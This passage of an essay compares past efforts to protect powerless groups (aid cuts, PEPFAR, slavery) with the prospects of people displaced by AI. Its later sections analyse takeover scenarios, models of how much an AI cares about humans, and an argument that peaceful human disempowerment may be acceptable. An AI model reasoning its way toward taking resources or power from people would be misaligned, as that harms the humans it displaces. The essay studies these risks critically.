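Both accounts could be right, because one mostly explains why aid budgets exist and the other mostly explains where the money goes. Suppose voters who care about poverty persuade their government to spend 1 billion dollars a year on aid, and the foreign ministry sends 700 million of it to useful allies. A study of where the money went would find strategic motives, although there would have been no budget without the voters' concern. If strategic interest also supports the total, the total should fall when aid becomes less useful strategically. After the Cold War ended, aid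 from the main donor countries fell from about 0.33 percent of their income in 1992 to 0.22 percent by the end of the decade. Some of the decline reflected efforts to reduce budget deficits, but the drop still suggests that strategic interest had supported a substantial part of the total. The remaining two-thirds is harder to explain without moral concern, although donors still had commercial and diplomatic interests.

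### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

In 1970 the United Nations set a target for rich countries to give 0.7 percent of their national income in aid, and most have never met it. According to the OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026), aid from its main group of donors fell by 23.1 percent in real terms in 2025, the largest annual fall on record. Aid dropped from 0.34 percent of their combined income to 0.26 percent, and only Norway, Luxembourg, Sweden and Denmark exceeded the UN target. For someone earning 60,000 dollars a year, 0.26 percent is 156 dollars and 0.7 percent is 420 dollars.

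| Donor | Change in aid, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| United States | −56.9% |
| Germany | −17.4% |
| France | −10.9% |
| United Kingdom | −10.8% |
| Japan | −5.6% |
| Sweden | +9.6% |
| Spain | +10.7% |

The United States accounted for three-quarters of the total decline. Its government froze foreign aid in January 2025, then cancelled most of the projects of USAID, its aid agency, and closed the agency. Donors cut aid even though their economies grew in 2025. The OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near-term* (2026) attributes the decisions to factors including budget pressures, international tension, defence spending and domestic priorities. The OECD expects aid to fall by another 6.9 percent in 2026, to 0.23 percent of donors' income.

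Fear of Russia did not reduce every kind of aid. Ukraine received $44.9 billion from donor countries and European Union institutions in 2025, much of it as loans, while the least developed countries together received $28.1 billion. Direct aid from donor countries to sub-Saharan Africa fell by 26.3 percent. These figures fit both Alesina and Dollar's account of donors' interests and Buchanan and Powell's theory that people who feel threatened become less generous to outsiders.

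In 2015 Britain tried to protect its aid by making the 0.7 percent target a legal duty, but if a government misses it, the act only requires ministers to explain why to Parliament. Governments could therefore cut aid without repealing the act. One cut it to 0.5 percent in 2021, and in 2025 another announced a further cut to 0.3 percent by 2027 to pay for defence.

### Why the American AIDS programme survived

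The President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief (PEPFAR), which George W. Bush started in 2003, pays for HIV treatment for about 20 million people, mostly in Africa. In July 2025 Congress cancelled about $9 billion in approved spending, including about $8 billion for foreign aid. The vote was 51 to 48 in the Senate and 216 to 213 in the House, according to AACOM's *Congress Cuts Foreign Aid Funding, Maintains PEPFAR* (2025). The White House had also wanted to cut $400 million from PEPFAR but dropped this to get the bill passed.

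PEPFAR was one of the largest aid programmes, so cost does not explain the exception, but it did have organised supporters among people whose votes Republicans needed. According to Christianity Today's *Congress Restores PEPFAR Funds in Last Minute Reprieve* (2025), churches and Christian aid groups had spent months calling and writing to congressional offices. Some of these groups ran clinics with PEPFAR money, so they had a financial stake in the programme as well as a belief in it. Other religious conservatives wanted deeper cuts and accused PEPFAR of promoting abortion.

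The Senate was also closely divided. Devex's *How the Senate saved PEPFAR but still greenlit billions in aid cuts* reports that three Republican senators opposed the bill in its first procedural vote even after the change. With 53 Republicans in the Senate, one more defection would have stopped the bill. This gave a few senators leverage over the White House, which they could use to help patients abroad. Senators also added wording to protect food aid made up of American crops, which American farmers had their own reasons to support.

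PEPFAR survived in a reduced form. *What We Know from the Latest PEPFAR Data* (Kates, Rouw and Nandakumar, 2026) compares July to September 2025 with the same months of 2024.

| People receiving a PEPFAR service | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| On HIV treatment | 20.4 million | 20.3 million |
| Newly started on treatment | 463,500 | 389,100 |
| Newly started on preventive drugs | 659,400 | 388,000 |
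| Served by the programme for orphans and vulnerable children | 6.5 million | 1.7 million |

The reported fall for orphans and vulnerable children may be exaggerated, because the government had made reporting on that programme optional. Still, existing recipients fared better than future ones, as with Britain's disability cuts. Doctors know who will fall ill if treatment stops, but nobody can identify who will catch HIV because prevention stopped.

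Congressional support for PEPFAR did not guarantee that its funding would reach patients. KFF's *The Trump Administration's Foreign Aid Review* (2026) reports that Congress gave the program $4.8 billion for 2026. But *Millions who rely on US-funded HIV/AIDS programs face uncertainty* (Kent, 2026) reports that 120 grants for HIV work were due to expire in September 2026 with no concrete replacement. *Controversy, Secrecy And Suffering After Year One* (Cullinan, 2026) describes large sums that the administration had left unspent.

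The administration has also begun to ask for more in return. By September 2026, 35 countries had signed bilateral health agreements with the United States, and the Democratic Republic of Congo and Guinea had also agreed to give it favourable access to their minerals. Ghana, Zimbabwe and Namibia refused the terms, mainly because Washington wanted sensitive health data. *US To Phase Out HIV Support For Namibia After Data-Sharing Impasse* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that the United States will stop funding Namibia's HIV programme after 2027. South Africa, which has more people with HIV than any other country, gets no further support because of political disputes with Washington. Support for patients in these countries now depends partly on whether their governments have something the United States wants.

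### How many people the cuts may kill

The most widely quoted estimate is that the American cuts will cause 14 million deaths by 2030. It comes from a study by Cavalcanti, Rasella and colleagues (2025) in *The Lancet*. They compared death rates in 133 countries from 2001 to 2021 and found that rates were lower where USAID spent more per person, after adjusting for income and other differences. They then projected what would happen if most of that funding were cut and not restored. Their uncertainty range was about 8 million to 20 million deaths.

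The projection assumes that USAID spending caused the lower death rates, that the cuts would reach 83 percent and last, and that nobody else would replace the money. Each assumption could make the estimate too high. Countries that received more aid may also have improved their health systems in ways the adjustments missed, and governments may protect the most valuable services when money is short. The stable number of people on HIV treatment suggests that they did so to some extent in 2025.

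Charles Kenny and Justin Sandefur of the Center for Global Development used a different method, multiplying American spending on each kind of programme by the estimated number of lives saved per dollar. In March 2025 they concluded that American aid was saving about 3.3 million lives a year, about half of them through HIV programmes. How many people die because of the cuts depends on which of these programmes survive. The toll is very uncertain, but even a small fraction of either estimate would mean hundreds of thousands of deaths.

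### What helps a protection last

A protection that costs little is more likely to survive because few people gain much by repealing it. But foreign aid was cheap too, and governments still cut it. Americans thought it was expensive; in polls they have guessed, on average, that it takes about a quarter of the federal budget, when the true share is around 1 percent. Aid also needs new money every year, so opponents can end it by doing nothing, whereas a ban on hitting children stays in force until somebody repeals it.

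Protections are safer if the people they help gain power of their own that opponents cannot easily take away. Black men in Louisiana had the vote for thirty years, but they needed federal help to keep it. Their descendants in Chicago and New York could vote without that help, and politicians there had to compete for their support. Most children gain such power when they grow up, but people who receive foreign aid gain no power over the donor country's elections.

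Organisations can defend a protection after the public has stopped thinking about it. PEPFAR's religious supporters were still organised 22 years after the programme began, whereas the American abolitionists disbanded their national society in 1870, just before Black Southerners needed it most. However, a financial stake in a programme is not enough to protect it. USAID's contractors had billions of dollars at risk and lost most of their contracts, probably because few voters cared about them.

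Entrenched law helps if someone can use it later. The Fifteenth Amendment gave Congress a power it could use again after decades of neglect, whereas Britain's aid act gave poor people abroad nothing a court would enforce. Both laws still depended on a government willing to act. None of these conditions is sufficient alone, and a few cases are not enough to determine how much each one contributes.

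### The worldwide ban on slavery

The legal ban on slavery is the most successful example of lasting protection. In 1800 slavery was legal in most of the world. Saudi Arabia abolished it in 1962, Oman in 1970 and Mauritania, the last country to do so, in 1981. No recognised government today allows one person to own another. When the Islamic State openly enslaved Yazidi women and girls in Iraq in 2014, governments around the world condemned it.

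The ban on slavery has several of the features that help protections last. Freed people became citizens in many countries, and their descendants would resist any attempt to restore slavery. Treaties and constitutions prohibit it. Most employers can hire the workers they need, so they have little reason to demand its return. Moral disapproval is also nearly universal, but nobody can say whether it would hold if slavery became highly profitable for whole industries again. There is some reason for doubt, because Nazi Germany made millions of foreigners work by force during the Second World War and the Soviet Union did the same to prisoners in its labour camps, though neither state restored legal ownership of people.

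Forced labour remains common. The International Labour Organization and its partners estimated that 27.6 million people were in forced labour on any given day in 2021, about 3.5 of every thousand people in the world. By comparison, roughly one American in eight was enslaved in 1860. The estimate counts people who work against their will under threat of a penalty, including 3.9 million whom governments forced to work. It relies partly on household surveys in 68 countries, which can easily miss people whom employers or governments keep hidden. In 2024 the organisation estimated that forced labour generates 236 billion dollars a year in illegal profits.

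Some of the gap between the ban on slavery and its enforcement comes from the law itself. The Thirteenth Amendment allows forced labour as punishment for a crime, and Southern states used this exception to lease prisoners, most of them Black, to mines and plantations. Alabama did so until 1928. The legal scholars Jean Allain and Katarina Schwarz found in 2020 that nearly half of the world's countries had no criminal law specifically against slavery, although none still recognised ownership of people. Migrant workers are more than three times as likely as other workers to be in forced labour. Most cannot vote where they work, and many could be deported if they complained.

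## What the cases imply for people who lose economic relevance to AI

Forced labourers suffer because somebody profits from their work. People replaced by AI would have a different problem, which is that nobody would lose much by neglecting them. If AI did nearly all the work, governments relied on taxes from AI companies, and machines staffed the army and the police, would moral commitment be enough to keep governments and firms serving everyone else?

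What the cases imply depends on who holds power. If some humans hold it, such as the owners of AI companies and the people who command the state, everyone else would rely on their convictions. AI systems might instead make the important decisions, and people would rely on whatever those systems cared about. The history of slavery, childhood, disability and animals applies directly to the first possibility but only loosely to the second, since everyone who protected these groups was human.

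Writers on AI have mostly drawn on other historical cases. The Intelligence Curse compares an automated economy with an oil state, and other writers discuss kings and aristocrats who lost their influence. These comparisons leave out the groups that outsiders made sacrifices to protect.

### What people would start with

| | Groups in the historical cases | People displaced by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Rights at the start | Few or none | Votes, property, full legal status |
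| Value of their work | Often high | Close to zero |
| Ability to speak for themselves | Full for some, none for animals | Full |
| Defenders | Outsiders with votes, money or weapons | Eventually only those who control AI |
| Cost of protection | Usually a small share of income | Large, unless output grows |

People displaced by AI would have to keep rights they already hold, whereas most of the historical groups first had to win theirs. Keeping rights should be easier, since repealing them takes effort. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, relies on this when it responds to the fear of gradual disempowerment. It argues that humans will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI, and that governments could direct redistribution towards people who lose their jobs.

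But people have lost the vote before while still doing valuable work. Millions of Frenchmen lost it in 1850, and most Black Louisianans lost it after 1898. A government could also let everyone keep the vote but make it count for less. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which robots join the workforce as legal persons and humans become a minority of the electorate.

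Planters, mill owners and egg farmers harmed the groups they controlled because they profited from them. Nobody would have that reason to mistreat people whose labour was worth nothing. But this isn't much reassurance, because doctors in the Nazi T4 programme were most likely to select patients for killing if they could not work.

The powerful would also have relatives among the displaced. Relatives helped disabled Americans a great deal, but some Nazi officials rescued only their own relatives. Imagine a country of 100 million in which 10,000 people control the AI systems and the state, and each of them cares about 50 people outside that group. Private gifts would reach at most 500,000 people, or half a percent of the population. The rest would benefit only if the powerful chose to pass a general law, as the American legislators with disabled relatives did.

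While automation is still under way, almost anyone might lose their job, so even people who care little about others have a self-interested reason to vote for a guaranteed income. That reason weakens once it is clear who owns the machines, and it may never be very strong. Anyone can become disabled, yet Britain cut benefits for future disabled claimants in 2026.

### How cheap support could become

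Great wealth would make generosity easier. If a country produces $60,000 per person a year, supporting one person costs $30,000 a year, and only a tiny group of owners has any income, then supporting everyone takes half of the country's output. If AI raises output tenfold and the cost of living stays the same, that share falls to 5 percent. If output rises a hundredfold, it falls to 0.5 percent.

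Countries have spent around half a percent of their income out of moral concern before, but rarely around 5 percent. Rich countries give about a quarter of a percent in aid, and Britain's campaign against the slave trade probably cost less than 2 percent. Rich countries do spend about a fifth of their output on pensions, health care and other social support, but most of the people who benefit can vote. By this standard, tenfold growth might not be enough to protect people who had only goodwill to rely on, but hundredfold growth might be.

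The cost of living may rise, though. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, points out that people need land, food and energy, and that technology can reduce how much they need only up to a point. Machines need land and energy too. Suppose 10,000 of the 30,000 dollars goes on land, food and energy, and their prices rise in proportion to the country's output.

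| Output per person | Cost of support, constant prices | Cost of support, scarce land and energy |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $30,000 (50%) | $30,000 (50%) |
| $600,000 | $30,000 (5%) | $120,000 (20%) |
| $6,000,000 | $30,000 (0.5%) | $1,020,000 (17%) |

In the last column, the cost never falls below a sixth of output, however rich the country becomes. The economics writer Noah Smith, who is otherwise optimistic about human jobs, makes a similar exception. According to Mohseni, Smith grants that if energy can be turned into computing power, starving humans to run more AI could be profitable.

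A fixed payment would also leave people far behind the owners. In the example with constant prices, 30,000 dollars falls from half the average income to one two-hundredth. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, argue that after full automation, nearly all income would go to the owners of physical capital such as computers and robots. They conclude that only policies that share this income would reduce inequality for long. A government could give everyone a stake in the capital, or tax it and pay a basic income that rises with the capital's earnings.

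Cheap support still requires somebody who wants to give it. The Nazi government could easily have afforded to feed the patients it killed.

### What the protectors would lose

The people who defended powerless groups usually had some power themselves. Dissenters, for example, had votes after 1832, and American churches had influence over senators in 2025. Full automation could weaken protectors along with the people they protect. If governments stopped depending on voters, a sympathetic citizen would have no more influence than the people she wanted to help.

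Those who still had power would then have to hold the conviction themselves. Few members of the 1807 Parliament were committed abolitionists, so it would probably have kept the slave trade if its members had not needed public approval.

The number of people who share power would also matter. In Engel's collection of dictator games, about 36 percent of dictators gave nothing. If thousands of people hold power, the generous ones can outvote the others or give more to make up for them, but if one person holds it, everyone depends on that person's character. Students dividing ten dollars are a poor guide to what a ruler would do, but the same reasoning applies to any mixture of generous and selfish people.

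Competition might also put generous people at a disadvantage. Suppose two owners start with equal fortunes and earn 20 percent a year. One reinvests everything, while the other gives a quarter of her earnings to displaced people. After 20 years, the generous owner has 30 percent of their combined wealth, and after 50 years, 11 percent. She is enormously rich, but if wealth buys political influence, the selfish owner has more and more say over what happens. A tax on both would solve the problem within one country. Rival countries have no common government to tax them, although Britain kept up its campaign against the slave trade while its competitors profited.

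All of this describes a finished transition, but people would still have leverage while it was under way. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for depicting AI systems as taking over one function after another unchallenged. The criticism is reasonable, because workers who expect to lose their jobs can strike and vote beforehand, and could use that power to obtain guarantees. *Position* (2026), which proposes taxing the use of AI, argues that governments must pass such taxes before they lose the incentive to do so.

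### Davidson's doubts and Kulveit's reply

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, doubts that automation would disempower everyone. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, he agrees that people would no longer earn wages. But if AI systems don't earn wages either, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems do earn wages, competition between them could push their pay down to the cost of running them, or governments could tax away more than half of it.

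Davidson also finds it hard to see how the leaders of a few powerful states and AI companies could lose control if their AI systems were truthful and followed instructions. The leaders would learn of the danger in advance, and a group that small should be able to agree on how to avoid it. A gradual loss of control would also give everyone time to respond. He guesses that all humans losing power to AI systems that follow instructions is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI that doesn't follow them.

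Davidson accepts that states lose a reason to serve their citizens once the citizens' work has no value, and that power could then concentrate among capital owners, executives and officials. Ownership is already very unequal. Growiec and colleagues report a Gini coefficient (0 is perfect equality, 1 means one person has everything) of 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for publicly traded shares. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) describes a model in which automation raises total consumption, but low-skilled households with little wealth consume less than they would have without it.

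Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, replied that people who live on investments or benefits rely more on the state, which has to enforce their property rights or tax others on their behalf. Davidson asked why this would be new, since everyone already relies on the state. A commenter answering for Kulveit said that pensioners who lose their pensions may starve, while workers who lose their savings can still earn.

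Kulveit also doubted that people with formal authority would keep real power. British officials still collect taxes in the name of the King, whose predecessors once had a say in what to tax and could spend the money. AI systems that served an institution's interests might similarly reduce its human leaders to figureheads. Another commenter objected that British kings lost their powers through rebellion and the threat of more, and that Charles I was executed. If so, the example supports the leverage view of politics better than it supports the idea that people lose power slowly and peacefully.

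Davidson's remedy is to give people capital. A government could tax AI, give everyone a sum to invest, and let them spend only the returns. At a 5 percent return, an annual income of $30,000 requires $600,000 in capital. In the imaginary country, that is ten years of output per person today, but one year's after output has grown tenfold. People's benefits would no longer depend on an annual vote of the kind that let governments cut foreign aid so quickly. The scheme would still depend on the government not confiscating the money.

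The two sides disagree mostly about what would happen to the elite. If Davidson is right, everyone else would depend on a small group of people, some of whom might have a conscience that campaigners could appeal to. If Kulveit is right, even that group might be unable to help.

### AI systems that could do without people

AI systems that held power themselves might still have reasons to treat people well. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2025) considers a superintelligent AI that wants resources and gives no weight to human welfare. If people can flee to a rival, an AI that takes too much from them will lose future income. If they cannot flee, a patient AI will leave them enough to go on producing, so that it can take more later. People could also refuse to produce more than they need to survive unless the AI pays in advance, because it cannot steal goods that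 don't exist yet.

All of these arguments assume that people have leverage because they produce something of value to the AI. The arguments fail if AI can produce everything itself at lower cost. Mohseni models what happens as AI approaches that point.

In the model, people get a share x of all resources and AI gets the rest. People's well-being is

1 − e^(−sx),

where s measures how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, people have everything (x = 1) and s is 1, so their well-being is 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. AI then makes people more productive. They are as well off as before when s times x equals 1, so they need a share of only 1/s. If s is 10, they need a tenth of all resources.

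An AI that does not care about people will leave them a tenth of the resources only if they have leverage. If its output would fall by 30 percent without human work, it would rather give people a fifth of the resources than lose their cooperation, so both sides can gain from a deal. If human work adds only 5 percent to its output, giving people a tenth is not worthwhile for the AI.

Threats have a similar limit. Suppose the AI needs nothing from people, but they could destroy 20 units of its output in a conflict. If it produces 100 units, it would rather give up a tenth of the resources than lose a fifth of its output. If it produces 1,000 units, the same damage is only 2 percent of its output, and it would rather fight than give up a tenth of the resources.

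Even when people are useful, they may gain little from it. An AI with enough bargaining power offers only enough to keep people working, or what they could keep if negotiations failed, whichever is more. Planters depended completely on enslaved workers and gave them little beyond subsistence. People who compete to supply the same thing also bid down its price, which is why employers hire strikebreakers.

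### How much care people would need

When people have lost both kinds of leverage, only the AI's care for them is left. Mohseni represents care by a number α between 0 and 1. The AI's payoff is

(1 − α) × κ × (1 − x) + α × (1 − e^(−sx)),

where κ, its capability, is how much of its own goal it achieves with one unit of resources. At the margin, giving people another unit costs the AI (1 − α) × κ and gains it α × s × e^(−sx). At the share people need, where sx = 1, the gain is α × s/e. So a selfless enough AI will give them that share, and the least care that is enough is

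κ / (κ + s/e).

If κ is 100 and s is 10, this is 100/103.7, or about 0.965. The result agrees with Mohseni's theorem for an AI with all the bargaining power. The theorem also gives a minimum for α that applies however the two sides bargain. To restore people's well-being of 0.63, the AI has to give up κ/s units of its own goal, so α must be at least (κ/s)/(κ/s + 0.63), which is 0.941 in the same example.

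| Capability (κ) | Minimum care under any bargain, s = 10 | Care needed if AI has all the bargaining power, s = 10 | Care needed if AI has all the bargaining power and s = κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.941 | 0.965 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 0.994 | 0.996 | 0.73 |

Small differences in care can have large effects. With κ at 100 and s at 10, an AI with care of 0.97 would give people almost 12 percent of resources, slightly more than they need, while one with care of 0.90 would give them nothing.

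The exact numbers mean little, because they depend on the model's units for the AI's goals and people's well-being. The important result is the upward trend in the middle columns, which does not depend on those units.

### Which assumptions drive the result

The last column does not rise, because there AI makes people more productive as fast as its own capability grows. The share they need shrinks from a tenth to a thousandth, so care of 0.73 remains enough. This is the model's version of the argument that great wealth makes it inexpensive to support people. Mohseni rejects that argument for an AI with "insatiable goals", meaning one for which extra resources become ever more valuable than they are to people. An AI that wanted a limited amount of something would not need nearly perfect care for people.

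Mohseni tested this by running the model with thousands of combinations of parameters. Where the AI hardly needed people, had strong bargaining power and could hurt them badly, the median care required was 0.98 if the value of its goals grew with its capability, and 0.51 if that value did not grow. The choice of bargaining theory made much less difference. When the AI hardly needed people, three theories all gave medians of 0.96 or 0.97.

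AI leaves people worse off than before only if it can take what they already have. Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI who favours giving AI systems legal rights, has argued that an AI that no longer needs humans also has less reason to harm them. Mohseni agrees that people would keep what they had if the AI could get everything it wanted elsewhere. But the AI could impoverish them without violence by outbidding them for land, energy and materials.

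Mohseni also assumes that AI will depend less on people as it becomes more capable, and that people's threats will not grow as fast as AI's output. But new kinds of work for humans might keep appearing, in which case people would keep some leverage.

The model can also describe human rulers. If AI remains a tool, α stands for how much the people who control it care about everyone else. Insatiable goals are less plausible for them, since one person can consume only so much, although competition for status or military power has no obvious limit. In one of Mohseni's calculations, 5 percent of the population controls the computing that AI depends on. This elite needs no care from AI until AI can achieve more than 92 percent of its full output without the elite. Everyone else needs care (α) of 0.81 when AI is only half independent, because Mohseni gives the majority less bargaining power and more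 to lose from conflict. With the elite's advantages, the majority would also need no care when AI is half independent.

AI systems that care about people would also have to survive competition with systems that don't. Suppose that caring systems leave people 10 percent of their resources, and that all systems grow in proportion to what they keep. If inspectors catch half of the uncaring systems and confiscate 15 percent of what those systems have, an uncaring system loses 7.5 percent on average, which is less than a caring system gives up, so the uncaring systems grow faster. If the inspectors confiscate 30 percent, the average loss is 15 percent and the caring systems grow faster. This is the same problem the generous owner faced, with a penalty in place of the tax.

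### Whether law would be enough

The economist Robin Hanson thinks people should worry less about AI systems' values. In *Prefer Law to Values*, a blog post from 2009, he compared a future with very capable robots to choosing a country for retirement. A retiree needs the locals to respect her property and leave her in peace, whether or not they share her values. Hanson argued that if robots used the same law among themselves as with humans, people could live comfortably on their "retirement income" in a vast and rich economy.

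In *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth*, Hanson (2016) acknowledged that people without enough assets, insurance or charity could starve. He was more hopeful about a future run by emulations, which are computer models of particular human brains. The emulations could easily buy up the planet but might not care to, and people today rarely kill retirees to take their money. Some emulations would be retired too, and would share humans' interest in stability.

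Retirees are a poor test of this hope because they vote, have adult children and belong to a group that almost everyone expects to join. Hanson's retired emulations would provide a similar third-party interest, but AI systems that never retire would not.

History also gives reasons to doubt that the strong would apply the same law to everyone. Courts in the American South enforced contracts between white people while the law treated Black people as property. Powerful people can rely on the law among themselves and still deny its protection to a group that has no way to force them to extend it.

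Mohseni's more general answer is that laws can protect a weak party by penalizing violations, but only if the penalties are large compared with what the strong party would gain. If AI output grows and the penalties don't, the law stops deterring violations. For the law to still bind when people have no leverage, something must enforce it. The enforcer could be another AI, which would have to care about people, or a restriction built into the AI itself, which is a form of alignment. So people would still depend on an enforcer's motives, much as Black Southerners depended on a federal government that stopped enforcing the Fifteenth Amendment.

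It would therefore help to settle the terms early. In Mohseni's model, people who can still stop the development of AI may do so even when both sides could gain from continuing, because the AI cannot credibly promise to share those gains once it is stronger. A binding commitment would solve this, but people have to get it while they can still stop development. The poor in Acemoglu and Robinson's model face the same problem, and the vote solves it. *Crisis without Collapse* treats voting rights and constitutional social rights as commitments of this kind, but argues that they last only with continuing political effort. That effort would be harder for people who had lost their leverage.

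### Whether a peaceful loss of power would be bad

Barnett questions whether people should try to keep power at all. He distinguishes violent disempowerment from a peaceful kind, in which humans hold a shrinking share of wealth and influence but the law still protects them. They could live on investments, as retirees do, and trade their land and other assets for what AI systems produce. Individuals might be much richer than today even if humanity owned only a tiny part of the economy.

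Barnett's example is the European aristocracy, which lost its dominance during the Industrial Revolution. Many aristocrats prospered by investing in industry, and most of the new wealth did not come at their expense. He also argues that sophisticated AI systems may have experiences and preferences that matter morally. Parents do not usually object when their children grow up and take over the world from them, and he thinks it would be arbitrary to object to AI systems doing the same merely because they are not biological.

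The moral argument has some force, because a person who values well-being wherever it occurs has little reason to insist that humans own most of the universe. But peaceful disempowerment could leave people without much say over their own lives. *AI welfare vs. AI rights* contrasts children and animals, who need others to protect them from harm, with adults, whose well-being depends mainly on legal rights to make their own choices. Displaced people could keep every comfort and still come to depend more on others for protection and less on their own rights. The abolitionists who never asked enslaved people what they wanted show the risk of letting protectors decide alone.

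The aristocracy is also a favourable example. Aristocrats owned land and capital and sat in the parliaments that wrote property laws. Most people today live mainly on wages, so they would enter an automated economy with much less to invest. Horses and mules did worse when machines replaced them. Mohseni notes that most of those in the United States disappeared after farmers bought tractors and people bought cars.

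Barnett does not count a transition as peaceful if AI systems steal people's wealth or make the planet uninhabitable. His moral argument can therefore be correct even if peaceful disempowerment is unlikely. Its likelihood depends on whether those with power would keep respecting the property of people who could no longer defend it.
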